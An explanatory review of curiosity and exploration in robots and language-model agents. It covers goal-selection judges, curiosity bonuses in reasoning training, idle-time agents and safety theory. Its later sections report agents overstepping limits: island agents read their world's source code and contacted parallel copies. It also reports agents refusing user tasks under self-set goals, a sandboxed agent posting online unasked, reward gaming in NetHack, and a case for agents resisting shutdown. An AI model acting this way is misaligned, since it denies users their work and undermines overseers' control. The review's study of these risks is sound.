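A robot can also infer what is relevant from what its user has rewarded before. *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning* (Morelli, Romero and colleagues, 2025) adds this bias to H-GRAIL, an architecture that Romero and colleagues had used to make a robot choose goals by recent improvement. The biased robot favours goals that share features with previously rewarded states, even if those goals haven't earned a reward yet. If its owner rewarded it for putting an apple in a bowl, it would lean toward other goals involving apples or bowls.

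Both in a two-dimensional grid world and on a real robot, the agent with the bias collected more of the rewards its user cared about than an agent with only intrinsic motivation, and it could still discover goals on its own. The advantage was largest in environments with many distracting goals.

Biasing an agent toward relevant goals raises their share of practice proportionally more when there are more distracting goals. Suppose an agent chooses evenly among four relevant goals and four distracting ones. Making each relevant goal three times as likely to be chosen as each distracting one raises the relevant goals' share from 50% to 75%, an increase of half. With 20 distracting goals, the same bias more than doubles their share, from 17% to 37.5%.

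This method doesn't require the user to explain her purpose, but it can't help until she has rewarded something. It may also pick up the wrong feature. If all the apples were red, the robot has as much reason to practise with red cups as with green apples, unless she tells it her purpose.

### Language models as judges of what is worth learning

POEL uses a language model only to pick objects. Other systems use one to pick the goals, on the assumption that a model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people find useful or interesting.

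Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, call their version ELLM. At each step, the language model reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as chopping down a nearby tree. The system compares each suggestion gᵢ with a description of what the agent then does:

r_I = maximum over i of similarity(what the agent did, gᵢ)

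The agent earns this reward only if the similarity exceeds a threshold, and only once per episode for each goal. Without the once-per-episode limit, it could keep earning reward by chopping trees.

The team tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling *Minecraft*, after adding many nonsensical actions such as eating a zombie. The language model's suggestions were mostly good, but the rewards the agent collected were a different mix:

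| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Contrary to common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Unsuited to the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

An agent can't get a reward for something it can't do, so the game filters out impossible suggestions. Foolish but possible suggestions can still be rewarded, and their share doubled.

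Even so, ELLM unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, while agents driven by novelty alone unlocked fewer than three. An agent that received only correct suggestions unlocked nine. Du and colleagues then trained new agents on seven specific tasks and let the old policies choose half of the new agents' exploratory actions. Only ELLM had some success on all seven tasks.

ELLM's language model suggests goals without regard to what the agent can currently learn. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combines a similar language model with the learning-progress rule. The researchers point out that this rule alone can keep an agent busy with endless trivial variations, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different ways. OMNI first weights each task by learning progress. A language model, told what the agent already does well, then labels the tasks as interesting or boring,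 and OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

Suppose an agent is progressing equally fast on two interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Under learning progress alone, the interesting tasks get about 2% of its practice. With the judge, each boring task is weighted by 0.001, so the interesting tasks get 2 / (2 + 90 × 0.001), or about 96%.

Zhang and colleagues also used Crafter, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one. Counting a task as learned at a success rate of 20%, the median results over ten runs were:

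| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the judge | 14 | 82 |

The judge's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, presumably because an agent that can collect wood reliably can also collect it five times.

The judge did almost as well as a rule that used the correct labels. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and in the main test every boring task was a repeat. In further tests, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks, or the same tasks under different names, and the judge still helped. The experiments are good evidence that a language model can recognise redundancy, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which of two quite different skills people would want.

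In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, the language model also proposed the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, while an agent that used learning progress on randomly generated tasks learned 2. Most random tasks were too hard, so sensible proposals probably explain much of the gap.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes the entire environment. Given similar tasks that earlier agents learned or failed, it proposes a new one and writes a program for the scene, the reward and the end of the episode. A second check compares the proposal with its closest predecessors and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. An agent then trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already learned. If the agent fails, the language model revises the task, for example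 by simplifying the scene, up to a set number of times.

After agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, for instance, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it. When an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. In one of five short runs, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected one.

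Removing either the judge or the record of past tasks made the tasks less diverse. Faldor and colleagues also measured progress by counting the solvable new tasks that a language model considered interesting. OMNI-EPIC also scored highest on that measure, but this is weaker evidence because a language model had already selected its tasks for being interesting.

*SENSEI* (2025) uses a model that can interpret images to judge which of two images is more interesting, then trains a reward on those judgments. The agent seeks out interesting situations and from there explores whatever it is least certain about. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) comes closer to a user's purpose. It prompts a language model to write training tasks that will help an agent complete one game, Craftax, preferably by isolating a single skill that holds the agent back. ELLM and OMNI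 have no such target, so they can steer an agent toward what people generally value and still miss what its owner wants.

### Do language models share people's interests?

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption behind these judges by comparing five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions, so a player who had brewed only one would do badly.

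People explored the potions gradually, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either kept repeating one potion they had solved or performed surprisingly poorly, and separate runs of the same model were similar. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as the university students in the original study, helped only a little.

These results weaken the claim that language models have absorbed human interests, but they don't refute OMNI. The models were choosing goals for themselves, whereas OMNI's judge picks goals for another agent and is told to make that agent's skills as varied as possible, which discourages the repetition that Molinaro and colleagues observed. The main models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now have stronger successors, but a follow-up with GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusions. The lack of variety between runs seems the more serious problem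 for designers, because thousands of robots that rely on the same judge may all neglect the same skills.

### When the route to a goal leads away from it

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made the best-known argument against directing exploration toward a chosen end, in a 2011 paper and in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They hold that the steps toward an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it. The first electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, whose developers weren't trying to build computers. Someone funding only work that looked like progress toward a computer would not have funded vacuum tubes. Selecting for closeness to the goal can therefore favor dead ends and discard necessary steps.

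Their main experiment used simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends came close to the exit. One search method kept the robots that finished nearest the exit and bred new ones from them. The other, novelty search, ignored the exit and kept robots that finished somewhere unusual:

novelty(x) = average distance from x to the k nearest places where other robots finished

In the harder maze, searching for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. Robots that headed for the exit got stuck in dead ends. Novelty search also explored the dead ends, but they soon stopped being new, so the search moved on to other parts of the maze.

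When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer walls so that robots could wander off into empty space, however, novelty search rarely found the exit. A kitchen is more like the open maze, since a robot could arrange its contents in new ways forever. OMNI, which Lehman and Stanley both worked on, addresses this problem. Its judge only tries to rule out pointless novelty and doesn't set a final goal.

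A purpose does name a kind of destination, so the objection applies more strongly to POEL. The agent with the heavy box had to discover that it needed a tool to move it. If its user had asked it to learn to move heavy boxes, a language model that didn't know what the tool was for might have left the tool off the list. POEL still rewards disagreement anywhere, so the agent could find the tool by chance, but it would start its attempts beside the box and earn extra reward for staying there. The Baxter robot that ran out of blocks got more only because its novelty drive led it to try asking for help, which had no obvious connection to assembly.

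A designer can reduce this loss by leaving some exploration unfiltered. Suppose an agent is progressing equally fast on 100 tasks, and an OMNI-style judge labels 10 of them interesting. A vital task that the judge mislabels as boring gets about one attempt in 10,000. If the agent spends a tenth of its practice on tasks chosen at random from all 100, that task gets about one attempt in 900. This shifts about 9% of the agent's practice to tasks labeled boring, most of which really are boring. That seems a small sacrifice for a robot that will work in a home for years.

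### When the judge is wrong

In ELLM, one skill was blocked because the language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent in Crafter needs before it can mine stone. Du and colleagues note that such omissions can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill, and suggest adding an ordinary novelty reward as one remedy.

Another ELLM experiment measured the effect of errors more directly in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies misplaced objects. The language model judged whether each object belonged in each location. It recognised at least 87% of wrong locations in all four rooms, but only 86%, 88%, 50% and 67% of right ones. During exploration, ELLM put objects in the right places more often than the competing methods did in three of the rooms, and its lead was much larger in the first two, where the language model was most accurate. Some of the errors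 were debatable. For example, the language model judged that a vase belonged on the living-room table, which the official answers counted as wrong.

Errors can also enter when a language model turns a purpose into drives. In *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots*, Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues report that an early version of their system produced valid missions 89.4% of the time and valid drives 84.1% of the time, on average. If these errors were independent, both the mission and the drives would be valid about 75% of the time. The drives were valid most often for stacking cylinders and least often for sorting them, the reverse of what the team found with the 2026 version. Testing one version on a few tasks may therefore reveal little about where the next will fail.

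### When the agent learns to satisfy the judge

Zhang and colleagues expect any judge of interestingness to become unreliable once a system optimises against it. They suggest, for example, that a task generator trained to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting might learn to exploit the judge's quirks.

How easily an agent can exploit the model that judges interestingness depends on what that model controls. In OMNI, the model only influences which tasks the agent practises. The agent earns its reward by completing them, so it gains nothing by making its behaviour look interesting. In SENSEI, interestingness is part of the reward, so an agent could learn to seek scenes that score highly for some accidental reason, such as an odd camera angle.

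Checks on whether an agent has succeeded can also be wrong. When Du and colleagues replaced Crafter's exact descriptions of events with those of a model trained partly on human descriptions, ELLM often rewarded achievements that hadn't happened. Performance fell but remained fairly good. In OMNI-EPIC, the code that checked for success matched human evaluators' judgments 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues keep that code separate from the reward, so the agent doesn't directly learn to exploit its errors. But false successes are still recorded, and later tasks may build on a skill that no agent has.

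*Motif* (2023) gives an example from NetHack, a dungeon game. Its agent earned reward for events that a language model preferred. With that reward alone, it played rather like a person, staying alive longer and gaining more experience. In one task, the researchers also rewarded the agent for reaching a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another creature looked like the Oracle, which earned it that reward. The language model's reward had apparently helped it survive long enough to find this trick.

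Zhang's team propose having people keep correcting the judge as the agent learns. The owner of a household robot, for example, could occasionally review what it has been practising and say which tasks were worthwhile. This would catch a judge that had drifted toward trivial tasks, but only after the robot had practised them.

Exploration can be unsafe even when the judge is correct. If the kitchen robot's purpose is to learn to handle dishes, a POEL-style reward will keep it near the glasses and encourage it to lift them. The reward will also favor any outcome the robot's models can't yet predict, such as the result of dropping a glass.

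## How do language-model agents split effort between exploring and the assigned task?

A language model can be the agent itself, as well as a judge of what another agent should learn. During training, it explores by trying various ways of solving problems, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour the methods that worked. In use, its weights usually stay fixed, and it explores only through its actions, for example by opening a file that nobody mentioned. A curiosity bonus acts directly only during training. Later exploration comes from the prompt, the software around the model, or habits left over from training, so there may be no β to reduce.

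### Why checkable answers narrow a model

Many developers train models to reason on problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and the result is the task reward. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

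Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

This favours whatever the model already does. Suppose it solves a problem by algebra in 60% of attempts and by geometry in 2%, and both methods give the right answer. In a group of 16 attempts, algebra appears about ten times on average, and there is a 72% chance that geometry never appears. Training therefore reinforces algebra far more often, and its lead grows even though both methods earn the same reward. When a later problem needs geometry, the model may never try it. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words.

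### A bonus for surprising answers

In *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count-based bonus. They converted each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the visits to each cell. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished new methods from old ones.

They then measured how surprising the model found its own answer. For an answer of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the bonus is

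B = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t before producing it. The total reward is

r_total = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here ω is the priority weight on curiosity, α rescales the bonus, and κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, κ = 2 and α = 1:

| | Confident answer (p = 0.9 for each token) | Surprising answer (p = 0.7 for each token) |
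|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.64 |

The cap keeps a wrong answer's score at or below −0.5, so it always scores below a correct one. Scores are highest for surprising correct answers and lowest for confident mistakes. An entropy bonus wouldn't make this distinction, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not on which one the model picked.

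A second version uses a critic, a network that predicts the final reward while the model is still writing. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, each trained on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model where those outputs disagreed. Ensembles that reward agents for exploring mazes use the same idea. The disagreement shrank steadily during training, as a count-based bonus would.

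The tests of both versions used a model with 4 billion parameters and four sets of competition problems. The surprise bonus raised average accuracy with GRPO from 48.2% to 50.6%. The critic version raised average accuracy with another algorithm, PPO, from 46.5% to 48.6% when it had 16 outputs, but only to 46.6% when it had two. These gains are small. On the AIME, an American contest with 30 problems a year, the surprise bonus added about 2.5 percentage points to average accuracy, which is less than one extra problem.

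The bonus improved variety more, raising the share of the 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%. Under plain GRPO, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference vanished during training. With the bonus, the difference persisted, as one would expect from a reward that punishes confident mistakes, so the model's confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

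### Signs of bonus-chasing

A model can earn this bonus by writing something strange and wrong, so Dai's team capped it, but the cap alone was not enough. When they kept ω constant during training, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. The bonus was meant to widen the model's search, but the model solved fewer different problems. On the 2025 AIME, the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 39.2% to 36.2%, with similar drops on the other two contests that used this measure. The model may have been chasing the bonus, or it may have failed to settle on good methods.

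The best schedule kept the bonus high early in training and then removed it abruptly. Gradual schedules averaged 48.7% and 49.7%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, the agent's score collapsed as its bonus approached zero, possibly because rewards in the game are rare, whereas a language model already earns task reward on many problems.

The formula for GRPO's scores implies that the cap also leaves a gap when every attempt at a problem is wrong. Plain GRPO gives all those attempts a score of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the bonus, their rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. If a group contains only the two wrong answers in the table, their scores are −1 and +1, the same as if one had been wrong and the other right. On problems beyond its ability, the model would therefore learn only to give more surprising answers.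 Giving wrong answers a reward of 0 instead of −1 would close the gap, because the cap |r|/κ would then be zero. But the bonus would no longer give confident mistakes a lower reward than hesitant ones.

Long answers are less of a problem, because B is an average and padding an answer with ordinary text doesn't raise it. But a few very improbable tokens can. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a B of 0.11. Replacing two of them with tokens that had a 1 in 10,000 chance raises B to 0.29. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a similar curiosity reward, with a penalty to keep a few such tokens from dominating it. The penalty matters more there, because the model's reward comes from the consistency of its own reasoning and isn't tied to checked answers.

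### Problems the model sets itself

A model can also explore by writing its own training problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to propose problems and to solve them. Each problem is built from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Running the code checks the answer, so nobody has to supply one.

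The model earns a reward for each problem it proposes, based on the share s of attempts in which it then solves the problem:

r_propose = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves once, 0.5 for one that it solves four times, and 0 for one that it always or never solves. A separate weight balances this reward against the reward for correct solutions.

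Zhao and colleagues intend the reward to capture how much the model can learn from a problem, but it measures only current difficulty. MAGELLAN, by contrast, compares predicted success at two times. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess among eight possible outputs. The model will guess right in one attempt out of eight, and the problem will earn about 0.53 on average, slightly more than a learnable problem that the model solves half the time. Zhao's team reject programs whose output changes between two runs, which removes most random ones. But a scrambling program gives the same output every time, so it passes this check and creates another form of the noisy TV problem.

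Even so, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, trained without human-written problems, improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Larger models gained more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and by more than 13 at 14 billion.

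However, a developer who cared only about mathematics would have done better with a comparison model trained on 484,000 human-curated examples than with the model trained on self-set problems. The comparison model scored 45.8% on mathematics but only 37.2% on coding. As in reward-free exploration, practice without an assigned task helps mainly when the agent will face many kinds of task.

Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters occasionally produced reasoning they found concerning during training. They call this an "uh-oh moment", give one example, and recommend more work on safety-aware training. The rewards were based on the difficulty of problems and the correctness and format of answers, so they did nothing to discourage such reasoning. Unlike OMNI's judge of interestingness, they also didn't depend on whether people would find a problem worth solving.

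### What an agent does while its user is away

Once people are using an agent, an override can confine its exploring to times when no request is waiting. The software agent in *Sophia*, which set itself 13 tasks in six idle hours, roughly follows this rule. A language model writes a short judgment of what the agent has done, and that text guides later decisions. The agent's drives are not intrinsic rewards of the kind used in training, because its model weights never change while it runs. The agent also adjusts the balance between exploring and helping the user. In one logged exchange, it set the weight on helping to 0.68 because the user seemed stressed, and in another it lowered the weight to 0.60 to leave more room for exploration.

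The rule confines exploration to time the user doesn't need, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do during that time. Sophia, for example, set itself the goal of publishing a reading list on a community forum and replying to the first three comments. This could do no harm because the experiment ran in an offline browser with a simulated user. On the open internet, an agent might post on a user's behalf without her knowing. Letting an idle agent read documents and reorganise its own notes is much safer than letting it send messages or edit the user's files.

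An idle-time rule also depends on the agent correctly judging whether the user is there. Sophia received a report on its simulated user every five minutes of simulated time. One report described the user as stressed and idle for an hour. The agent opened a breathing exercise, clicked the start button and waited three minutes. It then wrote that it had honoured its principles by addressing the user's stress. The log contains no response from the user, and the agent did not know whether the user had left the room.

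The pilot study gives no figures for how quickly Sophia stops its own tasks when the user returns. It completed thirteen tasks in six hours, an average of one every 28 minutes. If the tasks were equally long and the agent finished each one before responding, a request arriving at a random moment would wait 14 minutes on average. An agent that checked for requests after every action would respond much sooner, but might leave its notes half reorganised. It could avoid this by saving a copy before it starts and restoring it if interrupted. Sophia's design includes a priority queue for incoming events, which would make fast switching possible.

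Even an agent that stops exploring as soon as its user assigns a task can leave too little of a shared budget for the user's work. If the agent is limited to 1,000 model calls a day and uses 700 of them exploring overnight, only 300 remain for the user.

It's also unclear how much the idle-time tasks helped. Over 36 hours, Sophia's first-attempt success rate on hard tasks (those with more than eight steps) rose from 20% to 60%, and it needed about 80% fewer reasoning steps for problems it had seen before. But the study did not include an agent with the same memory that worked only on user requests, so the improvement may have come from remembering ordinary work.

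### Thirty hours without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied an agent with no assigned task. They connected a coding assistant, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the researchers reset the island and the conversation, but the agent kept its files, including one for events and one for knowledge. They ran 13 copies for 30 hours each. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

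The agents built towers, climbed hills, bowled with the rock, and tested how throwing works. Over time, different agents ended up doing very different things. One laid out a new figure on the ground, such as a butterfly or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Some occasionally rested, answering each automatic message with a single dot.

Cloos and colleagues then checked whether any of this was useful by giving these agents four goals, with an hour for each, and comparing them with 13 agents whose memory files were empty.

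| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that point without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest possible tower | About the same | About the same |

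The model's weights were identical in both groups, so any difference in knowledge had to be in the files. To confirm this, the researchers erased particular facts. The island has only enough cubes for two five-block towers, but a hard impact from the rock creates more cubes. Deleting every mention of this from one agent's files cut the number of towers it built from six to two, without affecting its other scores. Another agent had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump, which sends them much higher. Without its note about this, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point.

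Some of the beliefs the agents recorded were false. One agent noted as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never reached a raised platform in 30 hours or in the tests afterwards, although the other 12 agents all learned to climb by jumping. Another agent believed it had to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief. An agent that explores without a task has little reason to recheck a belief that doesn't hinder it, and may discover the error only when someone gives it a task.

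The experiment shows that undirected activity can produce reusable knowledge, but not that it is a good use of 30 hours, because the comparison agents had spent no time on the island. For someone with a particular job in mind, a fairer test would compare the exploring agents with others that had spent the same 30 hours practising that job.

The main instructions described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, but that description does not fully explain the behaviour. When Cloos's team removed it and shortened the instructions in five further runs, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the model made a large difference. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even with the description, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. This suggests that the tendency to explore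 came mainly from how each model was trained, though each also ran in its own company's coding software. None of the agents could simply stop, because the software kept prompting them to continue.

### One instruction to be creative

In other settings, a few words in the prompt matter a great deal. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid world in which 20 language-model agents must find food to survive. They can also talk, reproduce, and leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read and edit. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, and a run ends after 3,000 steps or when all the agents have died. The researchers varied the prompt and, in a separate condition, prevented agents from reading existing artifacts. Each condition had five runs.

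| Condition | Average survival of the population (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Physical rules only | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| Minimal guidance, artifacts unreadable | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote nearly twice as much as those with minimal guidance, but they neglected to look for food and hardly reproduced. Their populations died out after little more than one lifetime. This is a clear case of crowding out, although the neglected activity was survival and not a task from a user. The agents received no intrinsic reward. The instruction to be creative worked like a very large weight on exploration, but a designer who wants a milder effect has no number to reduce and has to reword the prompt and try again.

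The artifacts accumulated. Agents extended each other's notes into long chains, and some followed other agents' path markers to find food. But the populations that couldn't read artifacts survived longest, so the notes don't seem to have helped survival overall. *TerraLingua* attributes their longer survival to the lighter mental load of having less to read. The island experiment gives better evidence of useful knowledge, because its researchers tested particular skills and then removed the notes those skills relied on.

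### Doing more or less than people asked

Ordinary training on tasks could produce behaviour that looks like curiosity, such as a coding agent rewriting three neighbouring functions when a user asked it to fix one bug. If the program that scored the model's work in training ran only the tests for each bug, a large rewrite earned the same reward as a small fix. A prompt that encourages initiative could have the same effect. A developer would need to penalise unrequested changes in the first case and rewrite the prompt in the second, and lowering a curiosity bonus would help in neither.

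Cloos and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's coding assistant Codex write the island's code from a general description. Codex added a rule that wasn't in the description: thrown objects inherit the thrower's speed. The researchers didn't know how high objects thrown mid-jump could go until six of their agents discovered it. Codex received no curiosity bonus for adding the rule. It was presumably filling a gap in its instructions with something that seemed physically reasonable.

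The agents had no assigned task, but in early runs, before the researchers isolated them, they went well beyond the island they were meant to explore. Some read the source code that defined their world. Others found copies of the experiment running in parallel and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the names and arrangement of nearby folders that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The published instructions tell each agent to work only inside its own folder. The researchers also put each agent in a sandbox, which cut off its access to other files and to any network except the island's.

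Self-written goals can also lead an agent to do less than people ask. In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot a personality described in three sentences. At the end of each day, a language model reviews what happened, writes goals for the next day and adjusts the robot's intrinsic reward. In simulation, the robot ran out of battery on the first day with each of the five personalities tested. By the third day, it lasted the full 24 hours with every personality and had at least 72% of its charge left.

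The goals that the robot with the hard-working personality wrote for its third day included refusing tasks on other floors when its energy was low. This is sensible because the robot might otherwise stop in a lift, but it also means that the robot can refuse a user's morning request because of a goal it wrote overnight. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ordered the robot to explore when its battery was low. With the hard-working personality, it explored in six of ten trials and rested in three. With the playful one, it explored in eight.

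## Can exploration work against the people who set the task?

A robot that refuses an errand to save its battery inconveniences its owner, who can still change its goals later. Exploration is more dangerous when it causes irreversible harm or when the agent stops people from correcting it. Some researchers argue that certain kinds of exploration lead to these outcomes almost by definition, and a few recorded incidents show agents crossing limits people had set.

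### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Most research on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. This holds for a video game that restarts, but a robot that falls down the stairs may be unable to get back up.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption. Their agent lives one unending life and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its value is its expected future reward, discounted and then rescaled so that earning 1 at every future step gives a value of 1:

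V = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …]

Here γₖ is the discount at step k, and Γₜ is the sum of the discounts from step t onward. The agent's policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate,

V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1

where V* is the best value that any policy could achieve from the same history. Under the weak version, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero. Both are modest demands in one respect, because V* starts from wherever the agent is now. A robot at the bottom of the stairs counts as optimal once it does as well as anything could from there.

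The guarantee causes trouble because it covers "every environment". A kitchen robot might put a metal pan in the microwave twice, with bad results, and never do it again. In some possible world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, a third attempt would bring maximum reward forever. A program could simulate that world, so the robot's guarantee has to cover it. But the robot would see the same things there as in the real world, so it would act the same way and never make the third attempt. Its value would stay below 1 even though one more attempt would always raise it to 1, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt.

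Cohen and his co-authors call the general result the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps coming up, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will respond to it with every behaviour that a program could specify, for any finite number of steps, and will do so infinitely often. The proof assumes that there is "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach 1. An agent that could already count on near-maximum reward forever would have no reason to keep exploring.

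The theorem follows in one step. If some behaviour has at least a probability ε of causing an event E each time, the probability that E has still not happened after N separate tries is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε = 0.01, the chance that E still hasn't happened is 37% after 100 tries and 0.7% after 500, and it goes to zero as the tries continue. So every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops meeting situations in which it could cause the event with some fixed probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can't destroy itself. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may keep getting opportunities for E as long as these become rare.

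The theorem matters to the people who set the task because E can be any event, including a house fire or an injury to the robot's owner. They can guard against such events by making them inaccessible. For example, locking the gas supply makes one kind of fire inaccessible while leaving the robot free to explore everything else.

Waiting for an agent's curiosity to fade doesn't help. The theorem applies to Inq, among other agents, which explores according to how much information it expects to gain. Inq's probability of exploring falls toward zero as it learns, but it never stops exploring entirely. For comparison, an agent that tried an action at step t with probability 1/t would try it about 14 times in its first million steps and 28 times in its first trillion, and would never stop.

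### How far the theorem reaches

No agent in practical use has a guarantee of this kind. Atari agents and language models fail in many environments, and nobody promises that they would eventually master all of them. The theorem also doesn't limit how long this would take. At a rate of 1/t, the 500 tries in the example above would take about 10²¹⁷ steps. A real robot might start a fire on its first attempt, and that risk doesn't depend on the theorem.

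The result still matters despite those objections, because it shows that a natural-sounding design goal is a bad one.

If designers require an agent to eventually do as well as possible in any environment, the agent has to be reckless. The reward-free guarantee of Jin and colleagues involves a similar requirement, but within a limited number of episodes.

The alternative is to let the agent give up on some possibilities. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises its expected reward under its initial beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to it always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability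 that it always will is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring.

An agent may be wrong to stop exploring. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he could never rule out that he was missing something. Most people would call his restraint good judgment, but it depended on sensible initial beliefs. An agent that started with too much faith in undiscovered rewards would keep taking such risks. Cohen's team prefer to have a trusted mentor do the exploring.

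### Curiosity as an end in itself

The theorem concerns agents that explore to earn more reward later. An agent that values information for its own sake raises a different worry, because it loses something whenever people stop it from learning.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn roughly as human brains do, complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that researchers have put far more work into how agents maximise rewards than into which rewards they should have. He lists curiosity among his ideas for a field of reward design. A companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), classes it as a rare "non-behaviorist" reward, one that depends on what goes on inside the agent as well as on its visible behaviour. Byrnes thinks safe rewards must be of this type, because a penalty based on visible behaviour can't distinguish "don't steal" from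 "don't get caught stealing".

But he doesn't think curiosity is the one to choose. In *The technical alignment problem*, which he revised in January 2026, he imagines a very capable agent that is curious about patterns in the digits of π and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. The example is extreme, but it shows the problem with a drive that no number of digits can satisfy. How well the example fits depends on what the agent is rewarded for. As with television noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep getting reward from digits it couldn't guess, while one rewarded for learning progress would soon get none and move to another subject.

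Such an agent might also resist correction. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, and, if they dislike the result, switch it off and change its reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that this routine will fail once agents plan well enough to expect it. An agent with an unintended goal would plan around shutdown as it would any other obstacle.

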